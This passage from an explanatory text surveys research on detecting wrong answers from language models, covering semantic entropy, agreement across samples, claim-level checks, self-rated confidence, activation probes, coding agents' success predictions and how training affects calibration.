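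Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They had each model give its most probable answer to a question and then 15 more with some randomness. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the share rises from 25% to 50%.

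On four of the models Tan and colleagues tested, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, but the range for self-consistent errors was 0.36–0.54. The low scores are almost inevitable, because the researchers selected these errors for having no variation, so their entropy is zero and no right answer can have a lower one. The more informative result is that word probabilities also did badly, with AUROCs of 0.46–0.63.

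Different models often don't share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Asking a second model can therefore reveal mistakes that more answers from the first model would not.

Newer models have the problem too. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. Among questions with a wrong or made-up answer, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on GPT-5.4 across the datasets.

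Some of this apparent agreement probably comes from the way Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They turned each answer into a vector and grouped similar vectors, which can merge answers that differ by one digit. A measure that used the same similarities without forming groups scored 0.750 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.492. So the answers did vary, but the grouping hid the variation. But the ungrouped measure was no better than guessing on the same summaries with GPT-4.1-mini.

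Word probabilities can still help detect errors when all the answers agree. In those cases, Pawar and colleagues' measure of word-level doubt was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers scored lower than the median right answer.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two mid-sized open models factual questions, then repeated each question in about ten rewordings with different instructions and sampling settings. For 36% of the questions a model first got wrong, it never gave a correct answer or admitted doubt. For another 62%, it gave a correct answer at least once, but typically in only 13–17% of the rewordings, so its most common answer would often still have been wrong.

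Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" for errors that no rewording corrects, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. The 36% can include cases where a model gives a different wrong answer each time, and semantic entropy could detect some of those.

When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the 36% fell to 4%. But a question left the group if the model expressed doubt in even one version, and the model may have answered confidently in all the others, so more than 4% of errors could still reach a user without a warning. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the remaining errors, compared with 34% of the original group, though results varied widely between detectors.

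### Why agreement shows stability and not truth

Repeated answers come from the same model, with the same training and usually the same passages, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. A single answer is right 30% of the time, but the most common of 50 answers is right only about 1% of the time. Drawing more answers gives a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

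Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much wrong agreement comes from such fixed preferences. They used sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1 models gave to the same question. For each set, they used the other sets for that question to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared agreement in the simulated wrong majorities with agreement in the real ones.

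For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the real agreement on difficult multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced almost all of the agreement on both. A model's preference for a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most wrong agreement, though the study doesn't show where that preference comes from. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may be due to sampling, because their answers were collected using different procedures.

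Agreement is still useful evidence. In the same study, its AUROC as a confidence signal was between 0.61 and 0.85. Disagreement can also be misleading. One question in Pawar and colleagues' tests is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gave each of these answers in turn would have high semantic entropy without making a mistake.

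### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person may both be accurate but mention different facts, so comparing them as wholes doesn't work well. A checker can split the answer into claims, as for a support rating, and look for each claim in the other answers. The simplest method compares a claim with each of the other answers in full:

score(claim) = average probability, over the other answers, that the answer supports the claim

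Suppose the chatbot says the regional director must approve parental leave. Of five more answers, one says the same, one names the line manager and three don't mention approval. If the judge is certain in each case, the claim scores 1/5, or 0.2. A checker that only counted contradictions would give it 0.8, because four of the five answers don't contradict it.

In February 2026, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues compared this method with several others in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They had five models write biographies and short texts about science and geography from memory, and generate ten extra answers to each prompt. Checking whether the extra answers supported a statement worked better than checking whether they avoided contradicting it in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

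Another method collects the distinct claims from all the answers, links each claim to the answers that support it, and gives higher scores to claims that are more central in this network. A third turns a claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how well the new answers agree. For whole sentences, a checker can find the most similar sentence in each of the other answers and compare the two. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

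| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against full answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim turned into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best sentence-level method | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The best claim-level method had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and dataset, and the best sentence-level method scored lower every time. A sentence often contains several claims, and one false claim can be hard to notice among true ones. The simplest claim-level method was always within 0.01 of the best, so the network added little.

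Checking a claim by turning it into a question often fails because the question can have several correct answers. One claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model may say comedian, writer or presenter. These answers are all true, but they make the claim look doubtful. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but suggests the answer to the model.

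A system can also use claim scores to remove doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, however, this filter would remove about 27 of the 72 true ones along with about 23 of the 28 false ones.

Errors later in an answer can be harder to detect, because the model builds on what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first claim in a run. These follow-on claims also outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one. A plausible explanation is that once the model has written a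 false premise, it becomes more certain of the details that follow from it. A checker that finds one false claim should therefore examine the next ones closely, even if their entropy is low.

### Four choices and their costs

Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much writing as generating one, but with fewer answers the check can miss alternatives. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, the chance of missing it is 35% with ten extra answers and 59% with five. In practice, the benefit of more answers shrinks quickly. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five for their simpler methods, while Pawar and colleagues got the best average results with ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy with less computation.

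**Temperature** controls how random the answers are. At temperature 1 the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the most probable tokens even more likely. Changing the temperature takes no extra computation, but it changes the scores, so a cutoff chosen at one temperature is wrong for another. For answers one token long with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats.

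Sampling at a low temperature can hide the model's uncertainty, while a high temperature can add mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, but Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1. Pawar and colleagues tested classifiers that combine semantic and word-level signals, and found that the best setting was 0.5 for ambiguous questions and 1.2 for questions that need several linked facts. Developers have to test temperature settings on graded answers from their own system.

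Checking whether answers match word for word takes almost no computation, but it treats every rewording as a disagreement. Another method computes one vector per answer and compares the vectors, but it can miss a changed digit. Checking whether two answers imply each other is more precise but takes more computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each group of matching answers reduces this to nine pairs when all ten agree. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model for these checks, and the checks took little computation compared with writing the answers.

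Strict matching can also overstate a model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups. The three answers don't conflict, but their entropy is 0.64 nats.

The number of comparisons rises steeply with the length of the answers. With 25 claims and ten extra answers, comparing each claim with each full answer takes 250 comparisons. Comparing each claim with every claim in those answers takes about 6,250, which Bouchard and colleagues considered too much computation to test.

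The usual way to compare several answers is to search once and put the same passages in every prompt, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) does. This avoids extra searches, but it measures only how much the answers vary given those passages. If the search returns an outdated leave policy, all the answers may agree on the old number. *LODESTAR* (2026) warns of a related risk in systems that write one answer per passage and keep the one with the lowest entropy (the least uncertainty). A misleading passage can produce a wrong answer with very low entropy, so the system tends to choose it.

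The alternative is to reword the question and search again for each answer. This requires more searches and makes disagreement harder to interpret, since it may come from the model or from the search. Generating some answers from the same passages and others from new searches can help identify the source of the disagreement. If the answers agree when the passages stay the same but differ after new searches, someone should check the sources before trusting any of the answers.

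## Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right

A self-rating needs only one short extra request, in which the same model judges an answer it has already given, whereas comparing several answers requires generating them all. Self-rating also doesn't require passages or a second model, so it is often the first check a developer tries.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose a model wrongly says, as Mistral 7B did earlier, that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882. The most direct way to get the model to rate that answer is to ask for the percentage chance that it is right.

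> You answered "1892" to the question "When was A. A. Milne born?" How likely is this answer to be right? Reply with a number from 0 to 100.

You can ask any chatbot how likely its answer is to be right, even if its maker doesn't reveal token probabilities. However, the numbers chatbots give are usually too high, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The second method offers the model two verdicts.

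> Question: When was A. A. Milne born? Proposed answer: 1892. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false?

As with P(YES) earlier, a program reads the probability of "A" as the next token. Researchers call this P(True).

The third method turns the model's own answers into a multiple-choice question. It takes more computation because the model first has to answer the original question several times.

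> When was A. A. Milne born? (A) 1892 (B) 1882 (C) 1879 (D) None of the above. Which answer is correct?

The system shows the user the candidate with the highest probability and treats the probability of "D" as a measure of doubt. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* that without option D, the model has to pick a candidate even if all of them are wrong, and can look confident. The probability of the chosen letter is also misleading when several candidates are right, because the model splits its probability among them, as it did with "Paris" and "It's Paris".

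Ren and colleagues tested these methods with Google's PaLM 2 on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The length-corrected probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and the probability of the chosen letter had only 0.53. The probability of "none of the above" scored 0.73, P(True) scored 0.74, and a combination of the two scored 0.75. These gains did not appear with every model and task. P(True) scored 0.48 on the same questions with the older GPT-3, and 0.52 when PaLM 2 rated its own summaries of Reddit posts.

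### "Do I know this?" and "Is this true?"

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", its estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, made without seeing any answer.

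Answers to which that model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than ranking. On short answers, showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. Ren and colleagues found the opposite with PaLM 2, where showing the other candidates lowered the AUROC of P(True) from 0.74 to 0.69.

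The two papers also report different results with "none of the above", but these may be compatible. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options in an ordinary multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration got worse, because the model chose it too rarely. Ren and colleagues used the probability of this option to rank answers. That can work well even if the probability is always too low, as long as it is higher when all the candidates are wrong than when one of them is right.

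P(IK) required training. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The model then learned to predict the label from the question. On new trivia questions, P(IK) predicted with an AUROC of 0.86 whether the model would be right more than half the time. It reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.62 on school mathematics. Training on more kinds of task raised the school mathematics score to 0.75, although the training data still contained no problems of that kind.

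P(IK) can also reflect text added before the question. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question. P(IK) is less reliable when the added text is wrong. Incorrect hints for mathematics problems produced lower scores than correct ones, but still partly misled the model.

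Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a high P(IK) simply means that a question is easy for any model. They trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) averaged 46–48% on the questions only it got right, and 41% on those only the other got right. The scores therefore depend partly on the particular model, but the difference is small.

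Self-ratings can also become outdated when a developer trains a model on new facts. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, did this with seven open models and asked them before each answer whether they could answer correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the self-rating fell in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Further training on the yes-or-no judgement raised AUROC above its original level. Anyone who relies on self-ratings should therefore test them again after each update.

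### The same models before and after answering

P(True) and P(IK) come from different procedures and predict different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much a model gains from seeing its answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) makes a more direct comparison using nine datasets, three each on facts, mathematics and logic. Seven models gave a percentage before answering and another afterwards. The first prompt told the model to think briefly about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and possible ways to fail, without solving it. The second asked for the probability that the model's answer was right. The table shows AUROC before and after answering.

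| Model | Facts | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
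| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.63 |

The later rating was better in 20 of the 21 cases, but usually not by much. Calibration error usually fell too, for example from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-5.4 on mathematics.

Kale reports that the largest gains were in mathematics, but this is entirely due to Claude, whose ratings went from no better than guessing to an AUROC of 0.79. The other six models gained 0.02–0.04 in mathematics and 0.04–0.08 on facts. Claude's result may be due to a worked solution containing more to check than a single name or date, though GPT-5.4 also had worked solutions to check and gained only 0.03.

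The exception is Claude on logic, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A follow-up, Kale's *Beyond Calibration* (2026), gives 95% intervals of about 0.71–0.82 before answering and 0.65–0.74 after, so the drop could be due to chance. Claude's calibration error on logic improved from 0.34 to 0.27 in the first paper but worsened from 0.34 to 0.47 in the second. The second paper's result is more believable because its Brier score also worsened, from 0.32 to 0.46.

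The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude may also come from fewer datasets than the first paper suggests. Of the first paper's 24 AUROC and calibration figures for these two models, 22 match the follow-up's after rounding, but the follow-up describes only one English dataset per subject, with 1,650 questions in total. The two papers print different prompts. If they still report the same runs, the top two rows of the table are based on three datasets rather than nine.

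In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale also tested the models in Marathi, a language of western India. The ratings were similar to those in English when the questions were translations, but much worse on 201 questions about local events, which native speakers had written from Marathi news reports. A company's internal rules are probably even rarer in training data than local news, so good self-ratings on trivia are weak evidence that a model can rate its answers about parental leave.

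### What the activations add

Kale also trained separate probes on the five open models' activations from before and after the answer. The table compares the probes' average AUROC with the average AUROC of the percentages the models stated after answering.

| Subject | Stated percentage, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.66 | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.628 | 0.722 |
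| Mathematics | 0.62 | 0.634 | 0.668 |

The probes also did better after the answer, especially on logic. But in all three subjects, even the early probe had a higher average AUROC than the percentage the model stated after answering. For these models, using a probe instead of a stated percentage helped more than waiting for the answer.

Getting a stated percentage after the answer took 2.3–2.5 times as much computation as getting one beforehand, mostly because the model had to write the answer first. If the system was going to answer anyway, the extra computation is much smaller. To get some of the benefit without having the model write an answer, Kale trained a predictor in two steps. The first step was to train a late probe on graded answers, so that it gave each answer a score, such as 0.83. Kale then trained the predictor to reproduce that score from the activations before the answer.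 Once trained, the predictor needs only the question.

This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.731 on facts, 0.696 on logic and 0.652 on mathematics. Kale reports that it recovered 66%, 59% and 32% of the late probe's advantage over the early one. Calculating from the averages in the same table gives 58%, 72% and 53%, perhaps because Kale calculated the percentages for each model and then averaged them. By either calculation, much of what the late probe detected could be predicted before the model answered. This is possible because the models always picked the most probable token, so the question already determined the answer.

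With only 25 training examples, the predictor had a lower calibration error than an early probe trained on the same number. But its target scores came from a late probe trained on the full training set, so the method used many more graded answers in total. The predictor worked on new datasets in the same subject but not reliably across subjects. When Kale trained it on one subject, such as facts, and tested it on another, such as mathematics, calibration error was between 0.56 and 0.63.

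### When seeing the answer makes the rating worse

An earlier comparison had more mixed results. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, once from the question alone and once with their own answer in the prompt. The table shows AUROC without and with the answer, on trivia and on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset.

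| Model | Trivia | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.591 → 0.783 | 0.497 → 0.590 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.582 → 0.512 | 0.538 → 0.501 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.542 → 0.537 | 0.492 → 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.742 → 0.592 | 0.513 → 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.653 → 0.736 | 0.544 → 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.631 → 0.687 | 0.519 → 0.629 |

Seeing the answer helped three of the six models on trivia and five of the six on exam questions. But Gemma's rating on trivia got much worse, falling from 0.742 to 0.592. All the models were overconfident with both prompts. These models are older and smaller than the best ones in Kale's tests, so they may have been worse at judging answers.

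Liu and colleagues also tested whether the ratings respond to the quality of a passage. They gave four of the models a correct passage, an irrelevant one, or the correct passage with the right answer replaced by a wrong one. The models' confidence was higher with the correct passage than with the irrelevant one in 79% of cases when they were not shown their own answers, but in only 66% when they were. Liu and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer based on a misleading passage may mislead the model again when it rates that answer.

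The models gave higher confidence ratings with the correct passage than with the altered one in only 20% of cases when they saw their answers, and 21% when they didn't. Equal ratings counted as failures, so these low figures don't mean that the models were usually more confident with the altered passage. But they are a good reason not to rely on self-ratings to catch errors that come from a source.

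### Coding agents that judged better beforehand

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files and running commands. A failed attempt can waste a lot of time and money, so predicting whether the agent will succeed before it starts is useful, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) points out.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions made before and after an AI agent attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it could also read the patch (the proposed changes to the code). It could not run the program or its tests at either point. In a third version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving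 its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the early estimates ranked the attempts better than the ordinary late estimates did but were not well calibrated. Gemini's early estimates averaged 99%, so they could differ very little from one task to another.

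Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, but it fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to solve than on those it failed. Over the same period, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, GPT's barely changed, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64. A falling estimate was therefore not a reliable reason to stop an attempt.

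### What might explain the difference

Chance could explain the coding result. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50–0.75 before the attempt and 0.46–0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals also overlap. All three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt, but this would happen about one time in eight even if timing made no difference. The models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results are not fully independent.

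Each model also tried each task only once, so an agent could do well at predicting its success just by recognizing which tasks are hard. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) gave an agent several attempts at each task to separate this skill from judging a particular attempt. After training, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Recognizing hard tasks may explain why early estimates can do fairly well, but it doesn't explain why later ones would do worse, because the agent could still judge difficulty later in the task.

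Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the late agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

If this explanation is right, telling the agent to look for bugs should help. In another case, the ordinary late agent gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting agent gave it 25%, because it noticed that a different part of the program would still leave out the new information. That patch also failed. Across all the tasks, looking for bugs raised AUROC for Claude and Gemini, though neither gain was statistically significant. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same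 amount for good and bad patches, so it got no better at ranking them. Rescaling GPT's ordinary late estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting version. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

Bias towards its own work does not seem to be the main reason a model gives high ratings. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Both models' ratings may reflect the quality of the patches, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks.

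The kind of answer probably matters too. A solution to a mathematics problem usually shows every step, so a capable model can check it by reading. The programming tasks required changes to about four files on average, and a patch can fail because of code it doesn't touch, as in the library example. Running the program's tests could have revealed such errors, but the late agent wasn't allowed to run them.

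The early ratings also differed between the two studies, since Kale's models gave a quick percentage from the question alone, while the coding agents explored the program first. Kale's early prompt, unlike the late one, mentioned possible ways to fail, which may have made the early ratings more careful and the gain from seeing the answer look smaller than it was.

Reading more text can make a model more certain without making it more accurate. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems, then asked it whether it could solve each problem while showing it more and more of its own solution. Its replies moved closer to a definite yes or no and became better at predicting its final yes-or-no verdict. In this test, Fu and colleagues did not compare the replies with whether the solution was right.

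A better experiment would have a model attempt each task several times and would use equally careful prompts to ask for ratings before and after each attempt. It would also collect the later ratings both with and without test results. That would separate the benefit of reading the answer from the benefit of new evidence.

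## Why models approve their own mistakes

A model that judges its own answer without new evidence usually approves it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma first answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning, and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). They then asked it again for the correct answer.

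Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It approved 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, it approved about 740 right answers and 167 wrong ones.

| Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 740 | 167 | 82% |
| Rejected | 15 | 78 | 16% |
| All | 755 | 245 | 75.5% |

When Gemma rejects an answer, that is strong evidence of a mistake, because about 84% of the answers it rejects are wrong. Its approval is much weaker evidence, raising the chance that an answer is right only from 75.5% to about 82%. Gemma rejects only about a third of its wrong answers, so a company that released every approved answer would still release 167 of the 245 wrong ones.

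These rates give the yes-or-no verdict an AUROC of about 0.65. The confidence Gemma stated with its first answer reached 0.74, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens 0.76. The extra question therefore ranked answers less accurately than two signals the researchers already had. A graded verdict, such as the probability of "Y", might do better.

Gemma's leniency varies by task. In another test, it had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the pairs where "neither" was correct, it approved 34% of its wrong answers but only 55% of its right ones. Overall, 59% of its answers on these pairs were right, compared with about 70% of those it approved.

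### A second evaluation after the answer

A model that always picks the most probable token writes the answer that its probabilities favour. If its confidence came only from those probabilities, it would have no basis for rejecting that answer. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the model evaluates the finished answer again, in a way that is partly independent of how it produced it. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a country's capital, name the wrong city, and then notice that it doesn't look right.

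Gemma doesn't simply reject the answers it was unsure of while writing. The main evidence comes from its wrong answers. Token probabilities were no better than guessing at predicting which of these Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while its stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74).

The researchers then trained a probe to predict Gemma's verdict from its activations at the line break right after the answer. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so Gemma computes these before it processes the request for a verdict. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the answer was right.

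The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, right or wrong, not how well Gemma detects its errors. A probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would approve the same 68% of errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues take the result to mean that Gemma has more information about its own accuracy than it reports. The result more directly shows that Gemma's verdict is largely determined before anyone asks for it.

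Gemma seems to use this signal. When the researchers replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing only those activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

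### Judging answers from another source

The same study tested whether Gemma approves wrong answers it did not write as often as its own. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers: one plausible, one on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions.

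This result doesn't establish favouritism, because the two sets of answers differ in more than who wrote them. The prompt called GPT-4o's answers "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer", and some of them were much less plausible than Gemma's own errors. The questions also differ, since Gemma's errors cover only the questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o wrote wrong answers for every question, including the many that Gemma could answer. A model that would have answered "Paris" can easily reject "Lyon" as the capital of France.

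*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison, using six open models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models approved 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis corrected for how lenient each judge was and for how easy each model's errors were to accept. The odds of approval were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written the answer. A judge that approves half of other models' errors would therefore approve 70% to 90% of its own.

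The models may have approved their wrong answers because they made the same mistake again, which is a simpler explanation than that they recognised their own style. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem afresh, it gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Checking against the image didn't help much. After the researchers swapped the image for a similar one, the models still approved 66% of the wrong answers they had approved before, and 70% of the right ones.

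### The same answer with a different label

A label can also change a model's confidence in an answer when the answer stays the same. Chat programs label each message as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same exam answers in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked six open models how confident they were in those answers.

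The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The open models' total was 198–315% when the options appeared as their own answers and 135–243% when they came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked.

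Presenting the answer as the user's reduced calibration error and needs only a change to the prompt. It is unclear whether this helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones, because the study reports calibration, not whether the model rates right answers above wrong ones. In the main test, the models rated all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and lower confidence was likely to look like an improvement. The models' bias toward their own answers also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without options, which makes it more likely to be general.

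A model is also less likely to change an answer that it can see. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then choose again after advice from an invented second model. Gemma changed its choice 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid the first choice and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it. When the first choice was visible and the advice agreed with it or gave no answer, Gemma never changed its choice. The program sampled tokens at random, so some of the changes in the hidden version were probably due to chance, and the gap may overstate the effect of seeing the first choice.

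Labels also affect whether a model points out a mistake in its reasoning. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) planted errors such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the error in 40% of 30 cases, and in 90% when a user message also repeated the false claim. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 53% to 93%.

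Part of this gain comes from drawing attention to the claim, since in a test with one model, setting the claim apart without saying who made it also helped. The change did not make final answers more accurate, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. The label therefore matters to someone who reads the reasoning to find mistakes, but it may make no difference to someone who only uses the final answer.

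### How training changes confidence

A chatbot first learns to predict example text, in pre-training and supervised training. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reinforcement learning damages calibration and that more supervised training can restore it.

A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, "yes" is correct 70% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. Let p be the probability that it gives to "yes". Supervised training minimizes the average surprise,

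−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model's probability matches how often "yes" is right. Reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer maximizes

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. The model then always answers "yes" with complete certainty and is right 70% of the time. Real training methods limit how far each step can change the model, but they push in the same direction.

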